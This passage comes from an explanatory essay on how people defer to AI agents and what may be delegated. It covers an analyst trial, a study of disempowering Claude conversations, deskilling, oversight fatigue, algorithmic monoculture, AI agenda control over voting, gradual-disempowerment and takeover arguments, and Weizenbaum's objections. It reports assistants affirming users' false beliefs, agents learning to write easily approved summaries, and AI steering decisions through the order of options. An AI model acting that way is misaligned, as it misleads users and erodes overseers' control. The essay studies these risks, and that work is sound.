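| Saving effort | Analysts with an agent finished sooner | The researchers prepare both analyses, so that either takes one click |
| Reasonable trust | Both options were sound, and few analysts with an agent made serious errors | The researchers tell analysts that a coin decided the agent's preference |

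None of this evidence is decisive. An analyst might repeat an argument because it convinced her, or because it was the easiest thing to write in the box. The median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without, but the analysts chose their own group, and those who worked alone had less experience on average. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 without, but this comparison has the same problem.

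The trial therefore shows that the agent changed the analysts' choices but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the agent is persuading people, having it also present the other side might help, but if people are saving effort, they may skip the other side however well the agent presents it.

In a study described by TecnoAndroid, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". Some participants saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI system. They said "I don't know" far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Laziness alone is unlikely to explain this, because money should have made people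 work harder. People could also have trusted the suggestions because similar systems had been right before.

### Deference in everyday conversations

Outside an experiment, researchers can't randomly assign an AI system's recommendations, and they usually don't know what its users value. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) therefore looked mainly for the potential for harm in *Who's in Charge?*, their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit them. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could falsely tell her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

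Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one to rate the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For distortion of actions, asking "should I send this now?" about a minor message counts as mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe.

The conversations took place over a week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe category. This usually came from the assistant agreeing with what a user already believed, including elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution, and less often from invented facts. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and severe potential for distorted actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the same rate,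 a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In some relationship conversations, users asked what to say, appeared to send the AI's complete message unchanged, then came back for the next one.

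The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. They found signs of distorted beliefs, such as ending a relationship because of a false suspicion, in 0.048% of conversations, and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users who had sent a message written by Claude regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". Both rates are probably too low, because people who regret something may not go back and tell the chatbot.

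User ratings revealed only some of these problems. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, ratings were above average both where there was potential for distortion and where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their values, often because they had noticed and regretted it. A company that relied on ratings would therefore be more likely to notice messages that users regretted sending than false beliefs they had adopted.

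The classification is rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, two random ratings would be that close 62.5% of the time. The study also covers only Claude, whose maker employs two of the four authors. Because it analyzes each conversation separately, it can't show whether someone who asks fifty times what to say to her partner becomes less able to decide for herself.

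### Do people lose skills they stop using?

A study of doctors offers more direct evidence on skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from about 28% to about 22%.

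The result is more worrying because the doctors were experienced, but the study did not randomise exposure to AI. Critics pointed out that the centres did many more examinations after the software arrived, so tiredness or haste could have lowered detection. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the software. Retesting them after several weeks without AI would help show whether the loss lasts.

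Skill loss also has to be weighed against the benefits of the help that causes it. A doctor who always has working software may find more adenomas than she did before she started using it, even if she has become worse at finding them on her own. The loss matters most when the software fails, when she moves to a hospital that doesn't have it, or when she has to notice its mistakes.

There is less evidence about office work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, and found both hope and concern about the changes. People's worries about their skills are a reason to test those skills, but the worries alone can't show whether the skills have changed.

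### Can people supervise the agents they rely on?

Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

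Mitchell and colleagues argue that somebody has to supervise an agent while it works, because tests before release can't cover everything it might do and some of its actions, such as deleting files or making payments, are hard or impossible to reverse. Some laws also require this supervision. The supervisor is usually the user, who has her own work to finish. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, and keeps asking for permission. After a while she approves without paying much attention. She also gets less practice at the work, so she becomes less able to spot a bad step. In one study they cite, developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests.

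Training could make the problem worse. If a company trains the agent on approvals as evidence of good work, a tired supervisor's quick approval counts as much as a careful one. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, but the simulations of training on user approval make it plausible.

The evidence for lapses of attention is stronger than the evidence for lasting damage to people's abilities. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim of lasting damage partly with an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But brain connectivity while writing an essay is a poor measure of whether someone can supervise an agent months later.

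Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to assess, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not impossible. Others hope that better explanations will help. Mitchell and colleagues reply that reading explanations takes the same attention that people are short of, and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. Still others expect that better-aligned agents will need no supervision, but nobody has yet shown this, and training on people's preferences can reward agreeable answers over accurate ones.

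Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace. An agent could ask the user to record her own decision before it shows its recommendation, or stop before an important action and offer several options. It could also ask for fewer approvals, by working freely within set limits and presenting related changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could make sure that the person who checks an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it, and stop rewarding staff for sheer output.

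In the trial with analysts, those who had already stated a preference still gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. This suggests that recording a decision first would not be enough to stop people from deferring to the agent. A written record would at least show that they had changed their minds, so a colleague could ask why. Requiring reasons as well as a decision might make people harder to sway, but the trial didn't test that.

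Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. Suppose, using invented rates, that an alert supervisor misses 10% of such errors and an inattentive one misses 40%. If an employer plants ten errors and schedules a break or retraining for anyone who misses three or more, the test would flag the inattentive supervisor about 83% of the time and the alert one about 7% of the time. A fairly small number of planted errors can therefore be informative, though fewer than ten would be much less reliable because even an alert supervisor sometimes misses one.

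These remedies have drawbacks. Measuring how long someone takes to review an agent's work is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could misuse the data in performance reviews. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave the page open while they do something else. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so companies competing for customers have a reason to leave such features out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures but have not tested a combination.

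### When it makes sense to defer

Deference can be the rational response to good advice. Suppose an analyst is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, an agent is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the agent is:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

She should usually switch to the agent's answer. But if she is right 90% of the time on this kind of question, the probability that the agent is right falls to 31%, and she should keep her own answer. To defer well, people therefore need to know when their own judgement is reliable, and they may lose that knowledge along with the skill if they stop practising.

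The calculation doesn't apply directly to the farm analysis, where neither method was the right answer. An analyst could still reasonably assume that the agent had a good reason for its preference, since she didn't know about the coin. As TecnoAndroid points out, following a convincing and sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual independence. But she could easily protect herself by asking the agent for the best case for the other method.

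People also don't hand over everything an agent offers to do. In an experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants could choose an AI adviser or do without one. They declined AI help in 12% of cases where it would only advise them, 27% where it would draft something and 38% where it would act for them. The 27% figure is less comparable because the drafting tasks involved different situations. Still, the gap between the other two suggests that people are warier when an AI system would act in their place. Agents that start as advisers and gradually take on more of the work could avoid this caution, because the user never has to decide all at once to hand it over.

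Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. People who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation are their example of a loss that doesn't count. By this standard, an analyst loses little if she forgets the syntax of a programming language, but she still needs to be able to tell whether a comparison between farms is fair, because her client is paying for that ability.

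Advice can also improve people's judgements without replacing them. In the experiments on altered explanations, combining people's independent judgements with an AI system's recommendations gave better answers than either alone. That gain depends on people forming their own views, because if they copy the agent, there is only one judgement to use. An analyst who works through the problem before consulting the agent can still change her mind. If they disagree, she knows where to look for a mistake, whether the agent's or her own.

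## What happens to a society that leaves more of its choices to machines?

If thousands of analysts use the same AI agent, its preferences and mistakes spread to thousands of reports. A bias too small to matter in any one report can then change what a whole profession believes.

### Many people, few advisers

Suppose 1,000 farmers each ask an AI system which crop to plant, and the advice has a 5% chance of being wrong in any year. If they use different systems whose mistakes are independent, about 50 farmers plant the wrong crop in a typical year. If they all use the same system, they all plant the wrong crop together about one year in 20. The average number of mistakes is the same, but only the shared system can ruin a whole region's harvest. Even correct advice can backfire if everyone follows it, because the price of a crop falls when a thousand farmers plant it.

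Using several AI systems helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

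People can have good reasons to choose the same adviser and still be worse off as a group. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this can happen in hiring. Each employer may do best by using the most accurate screening program available. But if they all use it, they can hire worse staff overall than if each had used its own less accurate method, because a second, independent method can pick out good applicants whom the first missed.

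MIT describes a model of a slower effect, in which people who learn things for their own benefit also add to a stock of public knowledge. An AI agent that gives them good advice weakens their reason to learn, so they add less. Moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but with very accurate AI the harm to public knowledge outweighs the benefit. The model also has a tipping point, because sustaining public knowledge takes continuing human effort. AI systems that added to public knowledge themselves would weaken the effect.

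Some evidence supports the first step. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have got answers faster from ChatGPT, but those answers were private, so nobody else could find or correct them.

### How alike are the answers?

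*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of how similar AI answers are. The researchers gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests. They found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. In their main example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

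Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this test with 15 newer models. They had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. Jiang and colleagues had also shared answers from 43 models with them, and in those a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two main clusters. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

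The two teams also disagree about the baseline for judging how similar answers are. Jiang and colleagues used software that converts each answer into a list of numbers and scores the similarity of two lists. They treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and noted that answers to unrelated requests score close to zero. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared request explains only part of their similarity.

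Jiang and colleagues did not collect people's answers to the requests they gave models, so their study cannot show whether models are less varied than people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people on 30 requests per language and finds that the sameness of models' answers is widespread across languages. The gap in variety between models and people depends far more on how well a model handles a language than on linguistic features such as word structure.

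Similar answers from models make people's work more alike only if people use those answers. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this by giving ideas from GPT-4 to some writers of very short stories. Readers rated those stories better on average, especially when the writer was less creative, but the stories were more similar to one another than stories written without AI. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, although readers as a group got less variety.

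This effect may be easier to reverse than the name "hivemind" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues increased the variety of answers by changing the prompt, without retraining any model. A writer who asks for ten unusual metaphors can get something other than the river, though most people probably accept the first answer.

### Counting who decides

People can also lose influence over shared decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for RAND, proposes a way to measure this loss. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Moon and Boudreaux describe a decision process by its decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a question if all their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to keep this power. They assume that AI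 systems can belong to decisive coalitions, and they trace how small changes in who takes part affect these coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose influence. Organisations may remove them from decisions (human disenfranchisement). AI systems may join the decision-makers (AI enfranchisement). AI systems may also choose which options reach the decision-makers (agenda control). To track these changes, Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

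A committee of five that decides by majority vote shows how the measures work. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace people.

| People | AI systems | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
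| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten ways for people to reach a decision among themselves. After the third, the AI systems hold a majority and can make any decision without the people, who need at least one AI system's vote to decide anything. Control may shift even earlier, because the table assumes that every member votes independently. If two AI systems run on the same model and always vote together, they need the vote of only one of the three remaining people.

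Under the report's threshold result, there is an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides every question. An organisation could measure how close it is to this state. However, a committee of five that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, which is all five members. Counting coalitions is therefore not enough to show that people have lost control, and it is also essential to measure who belongs to them.

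The end state is part of the model's mathematics, but the claim that people could not return from it rests on separate arguments. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three: AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. These arguments are plausible, but their strength depends on the case. A town council could probably stop using an AI planning assistant within weeks, while a power company might need years to replace the software that balances its grid. Neither the end state's place in the model nor these arguments show how likely a society is to reach it.

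Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and what range of decisions an AI system handles. Changes over time matter more to him than any single figure. A drop in overrides is hard to interpret alone, because it could mean that the AI system has improved or that people have stopped checking it. Planting known errors, as an employer might do to test supervisors, would help show which has happened. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

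### Power over the list of options

Agenda control is the hardest of the three mechanisms to notice, because it can change an outcome without changing anyone's vote. Suppose three council members have to choose between a park (A), a library (B) and a car park (C). The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

A beats B with the votes of the first and third members, B beats C with those of the first and second, and C beats A with those of the second and third. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle. The council holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, and an AI assistant sets the order.

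| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option left out of the first vote always wins. The assistant can therefore get the council to build any of the options, even though every member votes honestly and the count is correct.

Members who see this coming can vote strategically. If the first vote is between the park and the library, the first member knows that the park would then lose to the car park, her last choice. She votes for the library, which goes on to beat the car park. By the same reasoning, strategic voting leads to the car park if the first vote is between the library and the car park, and to the park if it is between the park and the car park. The assistant can still get any of the three results, but it has to pick a different order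 of votes than it would if members voted sincerely.

If one option would beat each of the others in a direct vote, honest voters will choose it whatever the order of the votes, provided it is on the list. The economists Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo model legislators who make proposals one after another, and show that the last proposer is effectively a dictator under a range of conditions, including some in which many others have already made proposals. An assistant that only "tidies up" the final proposal could therefore have more power over the outcome than one that drafts the first.

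Real councils have some protection, because members can add options, demand a different order or ask what the assistant left out, and residents can protest if a popular site disappears from the list. These safeguards work only if somebody knows an option is missing, which is harder to notice when software has reduced thousands of suggestions to a page. In 2025, a UK government tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes. Officials also analysed responses themselves and found themes very close to the tool's. Without their own analysis, they would have had more trouble noticing an omission.

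### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend these worries to whole societies in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, people lose influence through many small changes, without any AI system planning it. Many other accounts of AI risk involve a sudden takeover.

The argument assumes that AI systems will become able to do nearly all the work and thinking that institutions now need people for. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates this with a hammer company where robots take over the production line and AI agents run the business. People would keep some bargaining power if some important work still needed them, so the argument depends heavily on how complete the replacement is.

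Competition can also push organisations to replace people. A hammer company that keeps its human managers may lose customers to one that replaces them with machines, and a slow ministry may come under pressure to copy a faster one. Each decision can make sense for the organisation that takes it, even if nobody wants the overall result. But customers sometimes pay more for human service, and laws can limit this competition by requiring every company to keep people in certain jobs.

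Institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they also do so because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A government that raised its revenue from AI companies and kept order with machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil-rich states are a partial parallel, since many of them depend little on taxing citizens' work and are undemocratic. But Norway's democratic institutions were strong before it became rich from oil and remained so, which suggests that dependence on taxpayers is not the only thing that keeps a government accountable.

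The last premises are that losses of human influence in one area cause losses in others and that people eventually can't undo them. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on influencing laws, and AI-made media could persuade people to accept the result. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend. Even if every company's system obeyed perfectly, the decisions those systems carried out could together leave most people without influence.

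*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing as stated. People who lost their wages could still own shares in AI companies, and governments could tax those companies and distribute the money. A defender of the argument can reply that many people own no shares and that the payments depend on a government's willingness to continue them. The essay takes more seriously a version in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned, meaning that they neither fully serve people's interests nor seek power.

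Other critics expect power to end up with a small group of people instead of with no one. A president or chief executive with obedient AI systems could ask them where current policies were leading and change course. But even very powerful people often can't change what their own organisations do under pressure from rivals. The difference may matter little to ordinary citizens, who would lose influence either way, but it matters for prevention because measures against a coup would not stop a drift that nobody is directing.

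Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out people's resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that slows it, so their society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Workers who fear for their jobs can organise, voters can punish a government, and countries can adopt AI at different speeds. People also act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a widespread belief that AI will soon replace everyone could likewise cause conflict long before it does.

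This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as the natural result of current trends. It gives less reason to expect things to go well, because Jedlička thinks the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions. Resistance also has to come early enough. Strikes work because employers need workers, and the premise about participation implies that workers would lose this power as machines replaced them.

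### Who gains from models of human choice?

Companies, campaigns and governments could use models of human choice to gain influence without replacing anyone. The simplest way is to build a simulated public, a large group of simulated people on whom they test messages, products or policies. A campaign might write 1,000 versions of an advertisement, show each to simulated voters, and send real voters only the most successful ones.

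Companies already sell simulated respondents, and even unevenly accurate ones may be good enough to rank messages. But enlarging a simulated public adds less certainty than enlarging a survey. Simulated voters that run on one model share its errors, so adding more of them reduces random variation but not bias. A ministry that relied on them instead of asking citizens could mistake the model's biases for public opinion, and citizens would lose a chance to raise issues that nobody had thought to ask about.

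In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge forecast a market in people's plans. Much online advertising competes for attention, but in an intention economy, companies would use AI assistants to learn what people intend to do, then sell that information to bidders who want to influence the decision. For example, an assistant that knew a user was tired after work could suggest a film, in a tone that suited her, because a cinema chain had paid for the suggestion.

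Parts of this market exist. Search engines have long sold advertisers access to people looking for a product, and since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the ads it shows users in many countries. A general market where companies bid to redirect people's plans during a conversation is still a forecast. Such a market wouldn't require especially good predictions, because people tell assistants their plans directly. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* treats the conflict between the interests of users and suppliers as a legal issue. A human agent, such as an estate agent, acts for a client, and lawmakers have to decide whether an AI agent must put its user first or may serve the company that supplies it.

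Coordinated AI personas are fake people that one operator runs together. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn that such personas could keep consistent identities for months, join different communities, adjust to replies and create the appearance of agreement. This could influence people even if no single message was very persuasive. Suppose a reader reasonably multiplies her odds that a claim is true by 1.5 for each independent opinion supporting it. If she starts at even odds, ten such opinions would raise her probability to about 98%. If all ten come from one operator, they should count as one opinion at most, which would raise it to no more than 60%.

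In 2025, moderators of Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there over several months. Some comments were written as if by people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. The case shows that AI personas can take part in a real debate for months before its participants learn of them, but not that they can change a country's opinion. In 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result. Models have improved a lot since then, but a campaign still has to reach people.

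### The case against a general loss of control

People can check competing AI systems against one another. In the trial with analysts, the coin toss roughly balanced the agent's influence on the group as a whole. Rival agents could have a similar effect in a profession, but only if their preferences differ, and the research on shared errors suggests that they often won't. Buying advice from three companies is therefore less useful than checking whether their systems fail on the same questions.

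AI can also help groups make decisions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had groups of British people discuss divisive political questions in writing. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and participants preferred them to statements by human mediators 56% of the time. Their views were also less divided afterwards. The model had some control over the agenda because it wrote the statements, but participants ranked several drafts and could criticise the winner before the model revised it.

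Good advice is also becoming available to people who could never afford it. A tenant can ask a chatbot what her contract means before she argues with her landlord, who already has a lawyer. Boudreaux, who warns about the loss of human agency, told RAND that AI had in many ways increased his own, because he can now build apps and simulations. He tries to write down his own ideas before asking a model. AI could give individuals more power over their own projects and less over collective decisions, so evidence of one effect doesn't prove or rule out the other.

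Institutions will have time to respond if the change is as gradual as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Industrialising countries eventually introduced factory inspections, unions and public pensions, though many workers suffered for decades first. Whether AI will allow as much time is uncertain, and it could also weaken the pressure that produced those reforms.

There is no direct evidence that any society has lost control of its decisions to AI. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes the wider loss of influence as a possible future, not a measured outcome. It also reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles, which could be an early stage of replacement or a lasting change in what people do at work. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring because, as Moon and Boudreaux point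 out, there is no widely accepted way to measure the loss. A government could start measuring it by recording, for each kind of official decision, who can propose options, who can reject them, and how often a person's objection changes the result.

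## Which tasks and powers may responsibly be delegated to AI?

A government that knows who can propose, reject and settle each decision must still decide which of those powers a machine should have. Joseph Weizenbaum, who objected to letting computers choose goals, took up this question in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was troubled that people responded as if it understood them.

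### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises deciding as a computation that could eventually be programmed, and choosing as a product of judgement, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors. For example, a bank's computer can decide that an applicant owes too much to get a loan, because somebody has given it a debt limit. Choosing that limit means weighing the bank's losses against what a refusal does to people's lives.

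In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these are correct. But he objects that computers would still reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that since nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, nobody should give one a task that demands wisdom.

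John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, read Weizenbaum's book as saying that computers can't reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) and said he saw no limit, in principle, to how intelligent a computer could become. But a computer learns about the world differently from a child growing up among people, so he expected its intelligence to remain alien to some human concerns.

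Weizenbaum also feared that a patient with a machine therapist would come to see herself as a mere object, and that this view of human beings would spread through the culture. Evidence of a cure wouldn't have settled the matter for him. He pointed out that surgeons had also "cured" mental disorders with lobotomies, which cut connections in the front of the brain.

### The replies of 1976

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book as arguing that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. In Buchanan's summary, the argument's premises are that it is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because language can't describe some of human experience.

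The first premise is hard to apply because, as Buchanan notes, people sometimes want to be anonymous, for instance when they vote. The conclusion also needs a further assumption, that a machine which doesn't fully understand someone treats her as less than a person. But a program that checks a prescription for dangerous interactions understands almost nothing about the patient, and few patients would feel demeaned by it.

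McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, disputed the second premise by pointing out that people who are both deaf and blind have very different experiences from most others, yet many develop a similar view of the world. The comparison is weaker than McCarthy suggests, because deaf-blind people still have human bodies, families and needs. It does show that understanding is possible despite large differences in experience, but not how large those differences can be.

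McCarthy thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, but he asked whether it would be immoral to try to build one and test it with medicine's usual precautions. Heinz and colleagues have since run such a test, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use a chatbot called Therabot or to join a waiting list. Among the depressed users, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, more than they did among people on the waiting list.

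The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist. It also doesn't refute Weizenbaum's main objection, since a patient could feel less depressed and still think less of herself as a person. Because that is a prediction about patients, a later trial could test it by asking them how they see themselves before and after treatment.

Other reviewers accepted part of Weizenbaum's conclusion for different reasons. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, agreed that computers would make poor judges or psychiatrists, because people in these professions need to share a culture with those they serve. He called this a technical judgement, not a moral one, which implies that it might not hold for a better machine. Lederberg (1976), a geneticist, was persuaded that compassion and judgement need a lifetime's experience of being human, and he wanted people to hold their human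 leaders to the same standard. He recommended treating each complex program as an experiment and trusting it only as far as experience supports.

### Would a better machine answer the objection?

Several of Weizenbaum's reasons would lose force if computers improved. Others would not, and one might grow stronger.

| Reason for refusing a task to a computer | Effect of a more capable machine |
|---|---|
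| Nobody can make a computer wise | The reason lapses if somebody does |
| Its experience is alien to human concerns | Good advice would weaken the reason, unless understanding requires a human life |
| It reaches decisions on unacceptable grounds | Greater accuracy alone would not help |
| People come to see themselves as objects | Depends on how people respond to the machine |
| Managers and doctors stop feeling responsible | The problem could get worse, because people check a reliable machine less |

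Accuracy may not be enough to justify a decision. Suppose 1,000 people watched a match and 950 of them climbed the fence without paying, but nobody knows which. A court that convicted everyone would be right 95% of the time, but the 50 who paid could complain that nothing they did counted against them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a similar case in the 1970s to question whether probability alone can justify a verdict.

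A human judge who convicted all 1,000 would do the same wrong, so the objection is to the grounds of the decision, not the machine. It applies to computers because many of them work from statistics about other people. It would not apply to a program that used better grounds and could show them. Buchanan made a similar point when he said that a program is less dangerous if people can follow its reasoning and question its assumptions. He also took from the book the test that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. The power to override alone is too weak a test, since the analysts who worked with Claude Code also had the final say.

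### Danaher's test for personal assistants

Most people will first delegate their own affairs to AI, rather than powers over others such as those of judges and psychiatrists. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher asks when people should let AI plan their meals, pay their bills or write to their friends. He finds no general objection that rules this out, and proposes that users consider what a task does for their abilities, autonomy and relationships.

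The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to do more without thinking. If thought is scarce, an assistant that books train tickets saves it for something important. The writer Nicholas Carr replies that a mind without exercise may lose the ability to think about important things too. Danaher describes an experiment with a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Players whose software showed them the permitted moves were faster at first. Players who had to work out the moves themselves went on to make fewer mistakes, and they remembered the solution better eight months later.

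Delegating a task can be worthwhile even if it means losing a skill. Danaher's bank sorts his spending automatically, so he no longer tracks it in his head, and he saves more money than before. He valued this task only for its results. He would be more careful with tasks that have intrinsic value, such as reading philosophy. He recommends doing without an assistant when the task is worth doing for its own sake, the loss of ability would spread widely and the practical benefit is slight. The likelihood of losing access to the assistant also matters. People short of money or time may gain the most from help, because scarcity takes up attention they need for other problems.

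Danaher uses Raz's conditions to assess autonomy. Cutting a thousand films to ten can help a viewer find options she values. He worries more about manipulation, and advises against using an assistant whose maker has abhorrent motives when there are few enough options to compare without help. He also trusts people to notice whether a choice has made them happy. Their own judgment protects them less than he suggests, since Chloe, in the earlier example, could enjoy her hotel without knowing what the assistant had hidden.

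Some acts are valuable partly because of who does them. The philosopher Evan Selinger objected to apps that send scheduled affectionate messages to a partner. If a woman texts her partner that she has landed safely, the information matters, and an assistant could send it. But "I'm thinking about you" may matter because she is thinking about him at that moment, which a scheduled message can't guarantee even if she means every word.

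Danaher notes that people often answer "I love you too" out of habit, with no more thought than it takes to use an app. Anyone who objects to the app must also object to the habit or explain the difference. The likeliest explanation is that a company controls the app, but he points out that some habits, such as automatic deference to social superiors, also come from outside. A critic could accept that both replies fall short, but the app would then be worse only if it made thoughtless replies more common.

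### Choices that make a person who she is

Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) suggests another reason to keep some decisions for ourselves. It discusses options that are "on a par", such as a career in law and one in philosophy. Neither seems better overall, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, a small improvement to one should settle the matter. Yet somebody torn between them would probably still be torn if the law firm offered £500 more.

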